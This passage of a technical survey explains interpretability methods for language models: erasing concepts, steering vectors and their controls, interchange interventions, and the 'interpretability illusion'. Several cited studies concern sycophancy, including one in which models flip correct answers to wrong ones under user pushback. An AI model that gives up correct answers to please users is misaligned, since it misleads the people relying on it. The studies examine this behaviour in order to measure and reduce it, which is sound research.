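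An eraser such as LEACE removes both copies if they are in the same hidden state, but another copy may remain at a different token or in a nonlinear form. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. The later probes lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy after a removal from one of the first seven layers, compared with 17 to 46 points after a removal from one of the upper layers. The layers after an early removal had evidently made the property readable again, so an unchanged output would not have shown that BERT can work without it.

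Removal can also be incomplete at the layer where it is done. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, removed the number of the subject (singular or plural) from BERT's last hidden state and tested the result with separately trained probes. Their completeness score is 1 if such a probe gives each value a probability of 50%, and 0 if it gives one value 100%. Iterative null-space projection scored 0.33, so the probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. Some of this confidence may be spurious, because every subject in a real sentence has a number, and the probes were therefore never trained on states without one. Canby and colleagues suspect that this accounts for much of the low scores.

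Even a complete removal may have little effect if later parts of the model compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model causes another layer to compensate for part of the loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect when they ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. The compensation was generally incomplete, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss.

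One cause that Rushing and Nanda identified is the rescaling of the last hidden state to a standard size. For example, rescaling $(3, 4)$ to length 1 gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. If we first set the first entry to zero, the state becomes $(0, 4)$, which rescales to $(0, 1)$. The second entry has grown from 0.8 to 1, although no later component has responded to the deletion. Another cause is a few neurons that normally cancel part of what a head writes, and cancel less when the head is missing.

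A researcher can find backups by ablating the main components first and then looking for others that have become more important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this for a known set of three attention heads. Ablating them revealed their backups with an AUROC of about 0.94. Ablating other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, gave an AUROC of only 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

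These experiments removed heads and layers, not directions, so their numbers may not carry over. One precaution when removing a direction is to project it out at every layer so that later layers can't write to it again, though they can still use other directions.

### A full case: giving in to pushback

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) applied most of this procedure to a form of sycophancy. They asked factual questions of eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and then objected to the answers, for example with "Are you certain about that?". A model that had answered correctly either switched to a wrong answer (a flip) or kept its answer (a hold). They wanted to know whether a single direction accounts for the difference.

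Difficult questions probably produce more flips, so a plain mean difference between flips and holds might only separate difficult questions from easy ones. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore used only the set $Q$ of questions that produced both outcomes, and compared the outcomes within each question:

$$v = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left(\bar h_q^{\,\text{flip}} - \bar h_q^{\,\text{hold}}\right).$$

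They fixed the criteria for a usable direction before collecting any data. When they left out one question at a time and scored it with a direction fitted to the others, the AUROC had to be at least 0.70. It also had to exceed the average for labels shuffled within questions by two standard deviations. No model below 7 billion parameters passed. Qwen-7B passed with an AUROC of 0.778, Qwen-14B with 0.720 and Llama-8B with 0.710.

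As a positive control, Aamir and Bin Adil used the same code to find a direction that separates conversations with an objection from those without one. The direction had an AUROC of 1.000 in all eight models. They infer that when the code fails to find a direction in a small model, the direction is really absent. But the control is very easy, since the two kinds of conversation contain different text. It shows that the code works, but the code could still miss a faint direction in a few dozen questions.

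They then projected the direction out at every layer and asked the model questions they had not used in the fitting. The table gives the change in flip rate in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | AUROC | Flip rate before removal | Change after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-8B | 0.710 (passed) | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
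| Qwen-7B | 0.778 (passed) | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

In Qwen-7B, removing the direction prevented about a quarter of the flips. The share of conversations in which the model withdrew its answer without giving another stayed at about 2%, so the model did not simply become evasive. This is decent evidence that the direction affects capitulation in that model. The other three quarters may remain because other directions also cause flips, because other parts of the model compensate for the removal, or because the fitted direction is only roughly right.

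Aamir and Bin Adil also conclude that the quality of a probe predicts whether its direction matters causally, but three models can't establish that. All three confidence intervals overlap. Overlapping intervals can hide a real difference, but Qwen-7B and Qwen-1.5B differ by only 2.7 points, with a margin of error of about 5. Qwen-7B and Llama-8B differ more clearly, by 6.2 points with a similar margin, but they come from different families, and Llama-8B fell into repetitive loops in 13% of the conversations, with or without the direction. Contrary to that conclusion, the direction that failed validation reduced flips more than Llama-8B's, which passed. Aamir and Bin Adil did not run the ablation on Qwen-14B, which would have been a fourth case.

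The direction may also encode something about the wording of the objection, which would be a confound. Each question appeared exactly once with each of four types of objection (simple, authoritative, emotional and social), so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different types. Aamir and Bin Adil checked for this by fitting a separate direction within each type. The cosines between these directions were all positive, which makes it unlikely that the original direction only detects the type of objection, but some were as low as 0.1.

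The largest gap is in the controls. The study reports no removal of random directions, and the rejected direction belongs to another model, Qwen-1.5B. The interval for its removal also includes a fall of 4.8 points, so the result doesn't show that removing a rejected direction has no effect. A better control would measure how much the flip rate in Qwen-7B falls when one removes some other direction from it. The validation step already provides good candidates, because it fits directions to 20 sets of shuffled labels, using the same questions and procedure but without the link to capitulation. If removing any of the 20 always reduced flips by less than 4.8 points, the permutation formula would give $\hat p = 1/21$, or just under 5%.

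## Adding a direction and ruling out other explanations

Adding a direction has the same weakness as removing one, because almost any large change to the hidden states changes what the model does. It also gives the experimenter more choices (the layer, strength and sign), and someone who tries enough combinations on the same prompts will probably find one that seems to work.

### Running a steering test

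Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, handles these choices by using separate data for choosing and for testing. The steering vectors were mean differences between paired examples, a method called contrastive activation addition. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the mean difference at every layer from one set of examples.
2. On a second set, steer in both directions at several strengths, and choose the layer where the two signs together have the largest effect.
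3. At that layer, choose the strength with the largest effect among those that, allowing for sampling error, cost no more than a fixed number of points on three general benchmarks.
4. Freeze the vector, layer and strength, and measure the effect on a third set. Keep the result, whatever it is.

Raj applied this to seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. The gain is the change in that answer's probability, positive if it is in the intended direction. The 109 distinct settings that the procedure selected had an average gain of 0.125 on the selection data and 0.124 on new questions, so hardly any of the effect came from selecting settings that did well by chance.

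The limits on side effects were less reliable. With an allowed loss of 3 percentage points, the procedure selected 55 settings, but only 44 stayed within that limit on new benchmark questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems not used in the selection, accuracy fell by 10 points on average, although only 14 of the 56 individual results showed a clear drop.

The effects also changed when the models wrote free text and another language model rated it from 0 to 4. Negative steering lowered the sycophancy rating from 2.29 to 1.35, and positive steering raised it to 2.77. But steering in either direction raised the hallucination rating from 1.86 to about 2.08, which looks more like damage to the models' output than control over hallucination.

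Trying both signs also catches vectors that work backwards. In the three-unit network, the probe $w_{-3}$ reads $i + j$ perfectly, but adding it lowers the output. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports mean-difference vectors in attention heads that also work backwards. One detected wealth-seeking answers in Qwen 2.5 14B with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding it made such answers steadily less likely.

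Torop and colleagues searched for such vectors, so their 45 examples don't show how common they are. But they also modified a standard method that steers many heads at once by flipping the sign for heads whose effect on later heads suggested they worked backwards. This improved the results in 27 of 30 tests, so the problem is probably not rare.

### What the usual controls exclude

The simplest control is the same model without steering. It shows whether there is any effect to explain.

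Adding random vectors of the same length as the steering vector tests whether any vector of that size would have the same effect. This is a fairly weak control, because a random vector has almost no overlap with any particular direction, so the model may hardly respond to it.

To make a vector from shuffled labels, the experimenter swaps the two members of each pair with probability one half before averaging the differences. The vector still comes from the same texts and procedure, but the swaps break its link to the concept. This control tests whether the effect comes from general variation among the examples.

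In the last control, which Sadeghi and Becker used, the experimenter scales a random vector until it disturbs predictions on unrelated text as much as the steering vector does. If the steering vector still has a larger effect on the behaviour, greater disruption doesn't explain the difference.

Raj ran the last three controls at each of the 109 settings, with 20 vectors per control. The table's last column gives the share of settings in which the mean difference beat the 97.5th percentile of the 20 control vectors, roughly the best of them.

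| Vector | Average gain | Settings where the mean difference won |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.124 | |
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random, matched for disruption | 0.003 | 84% |

The near-zero averages for the control vectors are weaker evidence than they seem, because the effects of opposite vectors, $u$ and $-u$, cancel when the pushes are small. The last column is more informative. If the mean difference were no better than its controls, it would beat them only about 5% of the time, so 72% is still a good result. In Llama 3.1, though, the mean difference beat the shuffled vectors in only 53% of the settings.

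Shuffled vectors are probably harder to beat than random vectors matched for disruption because some of them point in a similar direction to the vector being tested. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy and matched all vectors for disruption. The mean difference raised the score, a difference between two logits, by 4.23. None of 320 random vectors did as well, but four of 320 shuffled vectors did, so the mean difference narrowly failed their 1% test. Those four had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the mean difference, and a quarter of all the shuffled vectors had cosines above 0.5.

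To see how shuffling can leave so much of the original direction, suppose that there are 100 pairs and that each difference has length 1. It consists of 0.6 along a shared direction and 0.8 at right angles to it, pointing somewhere else for every pair. After random swaps, the average has a component of about 0.06 along the shared direction, with either sign, and about 0.08 at right angles. This vector is short, but its cosine with the shared direction is typically

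$$\frac{0.06}{\sqrt{0.06^2 + 0.08^2}} = 0.6$$

in absolute value, and the experimenter then stretches it to full length. More pairs would shrink both components equally and leave the cosine unchanged. Swapping exactly half of the pairs would cancel the shared part in this example, and Luo and colleagues did this within small blocks of pairs in a later experiment.

They also grouped all their control vectors by cosine similarity to the mean difference. Vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 produced, on average, 73% of the mean difference's effect. So the mean difference can steer better than every random vector even though many different directions steer nearly as well. This is expected if a large class of vectors is consistent with the steering results. Raj similarly warns that an effect specific to the learned direction doesn't make that direction the unique representation of the behaviour.

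Even vectors with a cosine near zero produced 29% of the effect. The effects of $u$ and $-u$ evidently stop cancelling when the pushes are larger. Perhaps the model strongly favoured one answer, and any disturbance weakened that preference.

### When the cause is shared with other concepts

A vector can pass all of these controls and still change something broader than the concept it is named after. For example, a vector against sycophancy should make a model correct users who are wrong, but a vector that made the model contradict everyone would also do this. Comparing the vector with random or shuffled ones would not reveal the problem.

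Luo and colleagues tested whether the vector merely opposes users. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored the answers in two ways. Steering improved the score when the user was wrong in all four combinations of model and scoring method, but lowered it when the user was right in three of them. When people rated free text instead, steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to users who were wrong, without doing harm when the user was right. Whether the vector seems merely to oppose users therefore depends on the measure.

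### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, turn this idea into a general test by comparing a steering vector with one built the same way for a rival concept. Their main example compares Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, with act utilitarianism, which judges an act by the welfare it produces.

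A model received each moral dilemma twice, once with a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons and once with an instruction to apply Kantian ethics. The average difference between the hidden states is the Kantian vector $v_K$. Replacing the Kantian instruction with a utilitarian one gives the utilitarian vector $v_U$.

They then steered the model on new dilemmas, and another language model scored every response for *both* frameworks, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $Y_K(v)$ and $Y_U(v)$ are the two scores under a vector $v$, the specificities are

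$$\text{Spec}(K) = Y_K(v_K) - Y_K(v_U), \qquad \text{Spec}(U) = Y_U(v_U) - Y_U(v_K),$$

and the result of the test is their average. An effect that both vectors share cancels out.

The positive control was to prompt the model with the instructions themselves. If prompting also failed to separate the frameworks, the problem might be the scoring or the dilemmas.

The last step is an equivalence test. Xu and Sun set the smallest useful specificity at $1/12$ (about 0.083), which is half a point on the six-point rubric used for scoring. They call a pair of vectors non-specific only if the upper 95% confidence bound on specificity is below this margin.

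Here is an example with invented scores:

| Condition | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kantian vector | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Kantian instruction | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Utilitarian instruction | 0.20 | 0.90 |

For the vectors, $\text{Spec}(K) = 0.64 - 0.61 = 0.03$ and $\text{Spec}(U) = 0.65 - 0.62 = 0.03$, so the average is 0.03, well below the margin. For the instructions, both differences are 0.75. The Kantian vector does raise the Kantian score by 0.14 compared with no steering, so it would seem successful to someone who looked only at that score.

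Averaging the two specificities matters when one vector is simply stronger than the other. If the Kantian vector raised both scores by 0.20 and the utilitarian vector raised both by 0.10, $\text{Spec}(K)$ would be $0.10$ and $\text{Spec}(U)$ would be $-0.10$. The average would be zero, which is correct because neither vector raises its own score more than the other score.

In the main experiment, prompting reached specificities between 0.74 and 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, while every steering configuration stayed below the margin. At the lower strength, 19 to 59% of the matched responses were identical word for word. However, the vectors were fairly short, and none had any useful effect on the new dilemmas. In Qwen, most of the identical responses were the same as the unsteered response, so the vectors were interchangeable in those cases only because neither changed the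 output.

A further experiment is more informative because it used stronger pushes. The vectors had either their natural length, which is the length of the mean difference, or twice that length. Xu and Sun ran the same test on an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. The table gives the average specificities.

| Model | Frameworks, natural length | Frameworks, double length | Tone, natural length | Tone, double length |
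|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| OLMo | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Qwen | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

At double length, the tone vectors are clearly specific in all three models, and each moves the responses towards its own tone. The framework vectors exceed the margin only in OLMo, but both lower the utilitarian score there, the Kantian vector more than the utilitarian one, and the quality of the text drops.

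The comparison is slightly uneven because the tone vectors came from instructions that only name the tone, whereas the framework vectors in the table came from instructions that also define the framework. Framework vectors from name-only instructions had specificities of 0.03, 0.12 and 0.08 at natural length, not far below those for tone. The evidence for a difference between tone and framework vectors therefore comes mostly from the results at double length, for which Xu and Sun report no name-only framework vectors.

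The geometry supports their conclusion, though. We can write the two vectors as $v_K = s + d$ and $v_U = s - d$, where $s$ is the shared part and $d$ the specific part. If both have length 1 and their cosine is $c$, then

$$\lVert d \rVert^2 = \frac{1 - c}{2}.$$

The average cosine between the framework vectors was 0.85 to 0.90, depending on the model, so the part specific to each framework makes up only 5 to 8% of the vector's squared length. For the tone vectors, the cosine was 0.2 to 0.5, so the specific part makes up 25 to 40%. The shared part of the framework vectors points in a similar direction to the change produced by asking the model to apply an unnamed ethical framework, so the "Kantian vector" mostly reflects a general request for ethical theory.

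One remedy is to steer along $d$ alone. Steering more strongly this way produced 25–40% of the separation that prompting does, without too much loss of quality.

The scores are somewhat unreliable. A second language model's Kantian scores correlated only weakly with the first's (0.22 to 0.34), although they led to the same classification of the vectors it scored. A vector can also pass when compared with one rival and fail when compared with another. For example, an optimism vector that outperforms a pessimism vector might still encode enthusiasm, which an instruction to be pessimistic would not produce.

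### Prompts on which steering backfires

Steering can raise the average score even when it lowers the score on many prompts. For example, if it raises the score by 0.9 on two thirds of the prompts and lowers it by 0.6 on the rest, the average rises by 0.4.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were among the first to study systematically how reliably steering works. For each prompt, they measured the logit of the desired answer minus the logit of the other answer at seven steering strengths, and fitted a straight line to the results. A negative slope means that steering tends to favor the other answer. In several of the 40 datasets they tested, the slope was negative for almost half of the prompts.

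Some of the variation came from how the answers were labelled, not from the behaviour. Steering worked better on some datasets when the desired answer was labelled A, and on others when it was labelled B. Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they built the vectors, so balancing alone does not prevent this.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* gives similar figures for 36 datasets in Llama 2. Steering moved about a third of all samples in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. We would expect 50% from a vector with no consistent effect. Reversals were rarer when the individual pairs' differences pointed in similar directions. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that this agreement also correlated with larger average effects in six newer models (0.63 to 0.82), but they did not count reversals.

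Newer studies still find prompts on which steering fails. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of the prompts did not respond to steering at the usual strengths. Much stronger steering shifted the logits on nearly all of them, but the text often became incoherent or drifted off topic. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the average effect was $+4.23$, but on seven of the 128 prompts steering had an effect of 1.5 or more in the wrong direction. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that steering almost never lowered a model's average accuracy across 12 tasks and six models, but it notes that this is compatible with many reversals on individual prompts.

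The first-order formula $\alpha\, g^\top v$ allows for reversals, because the gradient $g$ varies between prompts and its dot product with $v$ can change sign. The formula also fits a result in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), where a vector's effect depended mainly on the test questions and much less on the questions used to construct the vector.

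The claim "Adding this vector makes the model more sycophantic" is therefore usually too general. A better report gives the average effect on a stated kind of prompt, the share of prompts on which the effect was reversed, and the size of those reversals. The size is needed because the share includes even a reversal of 0.01, which hardly matters. For multiple-choice questions, the report should also give separate results for each answer label.

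### From a controlled effect to ordinary use

If a vector beats every control, differs from its rivals and works on nearly all prompts, that is good evidence that pushing the hidden state along it changes the behaviour for reasons connected with the concept. We still don't know whether the model uses the direction without steering, partly because the push may be far larger than any change in an ordinary run.

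Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared the effects of adding a vector and copying hidden states. They gave two models example pairs for a simple task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then either added a vector built from the outputs of attention heads on correct prompts, or copied the final token's hidden states from a correct prompt into the steered layer and all later ones. Adding the vector had 54% of the effect of copying in Qwen and 82% in Llama.

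But the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the hidden states for correct and shuffled prompts. When Shih and colleagues shortened them to that typical length, the effect dropped to 0.7% and 1.7%. In Llama, four other vectors of the original length did little or had the opposite effect, so the steering vector was specific in the usual sense. Its effect still depended on a shift that the model never produces at that layer.

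The direction may still play a part elsewhere in the model. Copying the hidden state from the correct prompt into that one layer had almost no effect either, so the model probably carries task information at other tokens or builds it up in later layers. Shih and colleagues also chose tasks and layers where steering was especially strong.

The size of an added vector is easy to check, and in some steering experiments it is within the natural range. Raj never added a vector longer than twice the average length of the mean differences at a layer, which makes it more plausible that those effects reflect what happens in ordinary runs. But a vector of natural size can still include components that have no effect, as $(1, 1, 0)$ does in the three-unit network.

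Stronger evidence comes from checking whether later steps of the computation use the edited value. Shih and colleagues trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a yes-or-no value that depends on the order of the moves. They left the written text unchanged and edited this value inside the model by adding the difference between the average hidden states for yes and for no, restricted to 16 dimensions.

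In two versions of the task, the model's next state followed from the edited value in 80% and 91% of test cases, compared with about 2% for equally narrow random edits. When the edit stayed the same and the next move changed, the answer changed to match. A vector that merely favoured one answer could not produce this pattern. The test works because the task's rules determine what should happen after the edit. Nobody can write down rules that exact for a concept such as sentiment.

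## Exchanging hidden states between inputs

When a task does have exact rules, a researcher can write them down as an algorithm and test whether the model follows its steps. Interchange interventions make this possible, because they copy a value from a source run into a base run. For a direction $d$ of length 1, the formula for the exchange simplifies to

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{base}} + d\,d^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

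Exchanging hidden states along $d$ tests whether the model ordinarily uses that direction better than adding a vector does. Someone who adds a vector has to choose its length, and may choose one far outside the natural range. In an exchange, the two runs determine the size of the change, and the new state has the same score along $d$ as the source state. The right answer also depends on both inputs, so a direction that only makes one answer more likely will fail on many pairs.

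Suppose a network follows the algorithm "add $i$ and $j$, then add $k$". If we replace its value of $i + j$ on the base input $(2, 3, 4)$ with its value on the source input $(6, 3, 0)$, the output should be $9 + 4 = 13$. Interchange accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the edited model gives the algorithm's answer. According to Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, an accuracy of 100% makes the algorithm a faithful explanation of how the network behaves under the tested interventions. The restriction to tested interventions matters because an intervention can itself supply part of the computation.

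### Learning which direction to exchange

Researchers rarely know $d$ in advance. In 2023, Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns it. The model's weights stay frozen. For each training pair, the method exchanges the states along the current $d$, runs the rest of the model and compares the result with the algorithm's answer $y_{\text{alg}}$. Gradient descent then adjusts $d$ to reduce

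$$L(d) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y_{\text{alg}} \mid \tilde h)\big].$$

Finally, the researcher measures interchange accuracy on new pairs. DAS can exchange several dimensions at once by learning a rotation of the whole space and swapping the first few rotated coordinates.

Exchanging single units would miss a variable that the network spreads over many of them. Wu and colleagues cite a small network as an example of what DAS can find. The network carries out an intuitive symbolic computation exactly, but only along directions that mix its units. However, DAS searches for a direction that makes the exchange succeed. Testing the direction on new pairs shows whether that success generalises, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the direction when nobody intervenes.

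### When the exchange does the adding

The three-unit network has the hidden state $(5, 9, 4)$ for the base input $(2, 3, 4)$ and $(9, 9, 0)$ for the source input $(6, 3, 0)$. Both inputs give the output 9, so copying the whole state does not change the output. Copying only $h_1$ from the source gives the state $(9, 9, 4)$, and the output is still 9. The algorithm predicts 13, so this exchange correctly indicates that the network does not use $h_1$.

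We now exchange only the component along $d = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The states differ by $(4, 0, -4)$, and the component of this difference along $d$ is $(2, 2, 0)$. Adding it gives the new state $(7, 11, 4)$, and the output is 11. Exchanging this component therefore changes the output, even though exchanging the whole state did not.

We can get even closer to the algorithm by using one vector $r$ to read the source's value and another vector $u$ to write it:

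$$\tilde h = h_{\text{base}} + r^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\, u, \qquad r^\top u = 1.$$

LEACE has the same form, using one vector to measure a concept and another to remove it. Reading $h_1$ and writing along $(1, 1, 0)$ adds $(4, 4, 0)$. The new state is $(9, 13, 4)$ and the output is 13, as the algorithm predicts.

It works for every pair. If the source digits are $i'$, $j'$ and $k'$, the output becomes

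$$(i + j + k) + (i' + j') - (i + j) = i' + j' + k,$$

so interchange accuracy is 100%. Yet nothing in the network reads $h_1$, and no later step adds $k$ to $i + j$. The intervention reads the difference in $i + j$ from an unused unit and adds it to the total.

In this network, DAS can't do the same, because it reads and writes along the same direction. To match the algorithm on every pair, $d$ would have to satisfy $d_2(d_1 + d_2) = 1$ and $d_2(d_2 + d_3) = 0$. Since $d$ has length 1, $x = d_2^2$ would have to solve $3x^2 - 3x + 1 = 0$, which has no real solution. But this result depends on the units of measurement. If we record $h_1$ in tenths, so that 5 becomes 50, the direction $d \approx (0.071, 0.705, -0.705)$ matches the algorithm on every pair.

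### The interpretability illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a general way in which an exchange can succeed along a direction that the model does not use. They combine two perpendicular directions:

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}).$$

The hidden state's value along the disconnected direction differs between the two inputs, but no later component is affected by it. Changing the value along the dormant direction can change the output, but this value is the same for both inputs. Exchanging values along either direction alone therefore leaves the output unchanged. Exchanging along $v$ can change the output because the difference in the disconnected direction moves the state along the dormant one.

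Their toy network turns a number $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and computes the output with weights $(0, 2, 1)$, so it returns $x$. The third unit carries the signal, the first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. With $x = 1$ in the base and $x = 5$ in the source, an exchange along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as copying the third unit from the source would give.

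Makelov and colleagues also looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, using unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had found that certain attention heads pass on information about which of the two positions holds the repeated name, and that later heads use it to find the other name. The source sentence lists the names in the opposite order, so successfully exchanging the position information makes the model favor "John" over "Mary".

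They used DAS on the hidden state after layer 8 (counting layers from 0) and inside that layer's MLP. The MLP is a block that computes 3,072 numbers and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the hidden state. That matrix has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions. The earlier work had found no important role for this block in the task.

The table shows the percentage by which each exchange reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

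| What the exchange copied | MLP block | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part in the null space | 0% | 13.9% |

For the hidden state, the last two rows cover only the three later heads most important for the task, because every direction in the hidden state affects at least one later component.

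In the MLP block, the learned direction had a considerable effect, but removing its null-space part eliminated most of it, and copying the whole block slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name. In the hidden state, the learned direction, the same direction without its null-space part, and the full copy all had similar effects. The learned direction there also had a cosine of 0.78 with the gradient of the later heads' attention. So DAS found a plausible direction in the hidden state but a suspicious one in the MLP block.

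### Can such directions be meaningful?

Wu and colleagues reply that such directions are not illusory. Hidden states vary with the input along many directions, including some that the next component ignores. A direction that captures this variation will therefore usually overlap with the null space, even if it is a good description of what the network does.

They support this with the toy network, where the third unit clearly carries the signal. The part of $(0, 0, 1)$ that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. An exchange along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so Makelov and colleagues' test would seem to reject the correct unit.

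However, this calculation leaves the vector at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues stretch it to length 1 before exchanging along it, which makes the output 5, so the third unit passes their test. The illusory direction also passes. The output depends only on the hidden state's component along $(0, 2, 1)$, so the readable parts of both vectors point the same way and give the same result. The test therefore can't distinguish the two in the network that was meant to illustrate their difference. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer can make the illusory direction take the role of the third unit.

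The disagreement about GPT-2 is therefore more important. The MLP block may contain two signals about the names' positions that normally cancel, and the exchange may change only one of them. Wu and colleagues compare this to computing $x$ as $x - x + x$, which copies the input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues find this explanation unlikely, partly because they found an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random matrices. That is a strong argument, since random weights could hardly contain a mechanism that the model learned for this task.

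Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP direction had much effect. Its interchange accuracy was only 4.2%, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that the log-odds measure can exaggerate small effects, since lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the log-odds by about 50%. But GPT-2 usually starts with odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name, and cutting the log-odds by 46.7% leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. Although this rarely changes the answer, it is a large effect for a block that apparently plays no important role.

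Their criticism of a second experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, and it probably won't work for other facts.

The two groups largely agree about the hidden state. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found a direction after layer 8 with an interchange accuracy of about 70%, compared with 4% in the MLP block. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The 2023 version recommends running DAS on the hidden state, where it can't bypass information that flows around a block, and checking the result with more than the final answers.

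### Harmless and harmful departures from natural states

In 2025, Grant and colleagues found that common interventions often create states that the model does not produce on its own. Some of these states are harmless, for example because they differ from natural ones only in the null space of the later weights. Others are harmful because they activate pathways that are normally inactive and so change the model's behaviour. Grant and colleagues proposed a training objective that keeps the edited states closer to natural ones.

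In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, the natural states have the form $(x, 0, x)$. Changing $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 0, 1)$ is harmless because the first unit doesn't affect the output. Changing $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$ is harmful because it also changes the second unit, which affects the output but is zero on every input.

But an exchange can also mislead us when the state it creates is natural. The state $(9, 13, 4)$, which we got by reading $h_1$ and writing along $(1, 1, 0)$, is what the three-unit network produces for the input $(6, 3, 4)$, so it passes any check for naturalness. However, the intervention makes an unnatural connection between $h_1$ and the output.

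### With enough freedom, any algorithm fits

DAS allows only rotations between the hidden state and the algorithm's variables. If a variable isn't stored along straight directions, a more flexible map might find it. In 2025, Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and Pimentel proved that too much flexibility makes the test worthless. With unrestricted invertible maps, including nonlinear ones, any algorithm fits any network perfectly, provided that:

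- the possible inputs are countable,
- different inputs always produce different hidden states,
- the later layers can produce every answer, even from states that no input produces,
- the steps of the algorithm can be matched in order to the layers of the network,
- the network gives the algorithm's final answers on ordinary inputs.

The three-unit network violates the second assumption, since $(2, 3, 4)$ and $(3, 2, 4)$ give the same hidden state, but language models almost always satisfy it. A flexible map can then work like a lookup table that labels each hidden state with the values of the algorithm's variables. When an exchange combines labels from two inputs, the map sends the combination to some hidden state that happens to produce the right answer.

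The same study reached 100% interchange accuracy on the task with Mary and John in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. So we can learn little about the network from a perfect score with a very flexible map unless we have separate evidence that the network stores its variables in the way the map assumes.

### Parasite features

The problem remains even when the maps are linear. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove that an invertible linear map can connect two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output. The map reads a value along the first direction and writes it along the second, as in the three-unit network. Unlike in the illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe, the model may use both directions, though not together.

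In their main example, the gender of the subject controls the number of the verb. The false algorithm outputs "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter". Suppose sentences about women score at least 9 along a gender direction, sentences about men score at most $-9$, and scores within each group differ by at most 2. Every sentence scores between $-3$ and $-2$ along a direction for verb number. The model produces a plural verb when this score is above 1 and a singular verb when it is below $-1$.

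Let the map turn each unit of difference in gender into a push of $c$ along the verb direction. An exchange from a woman to a man pushes the state by at least $18c$, which must be enough to move it from $-3$ past 1. An exchange between two men pushes it by at most $2c$, which must not move it from $-2$ past $-1$. Any $c$ between $4/18 \approx 0.22$ and $1/2$ will do. In general, a suitable $c$ exists if

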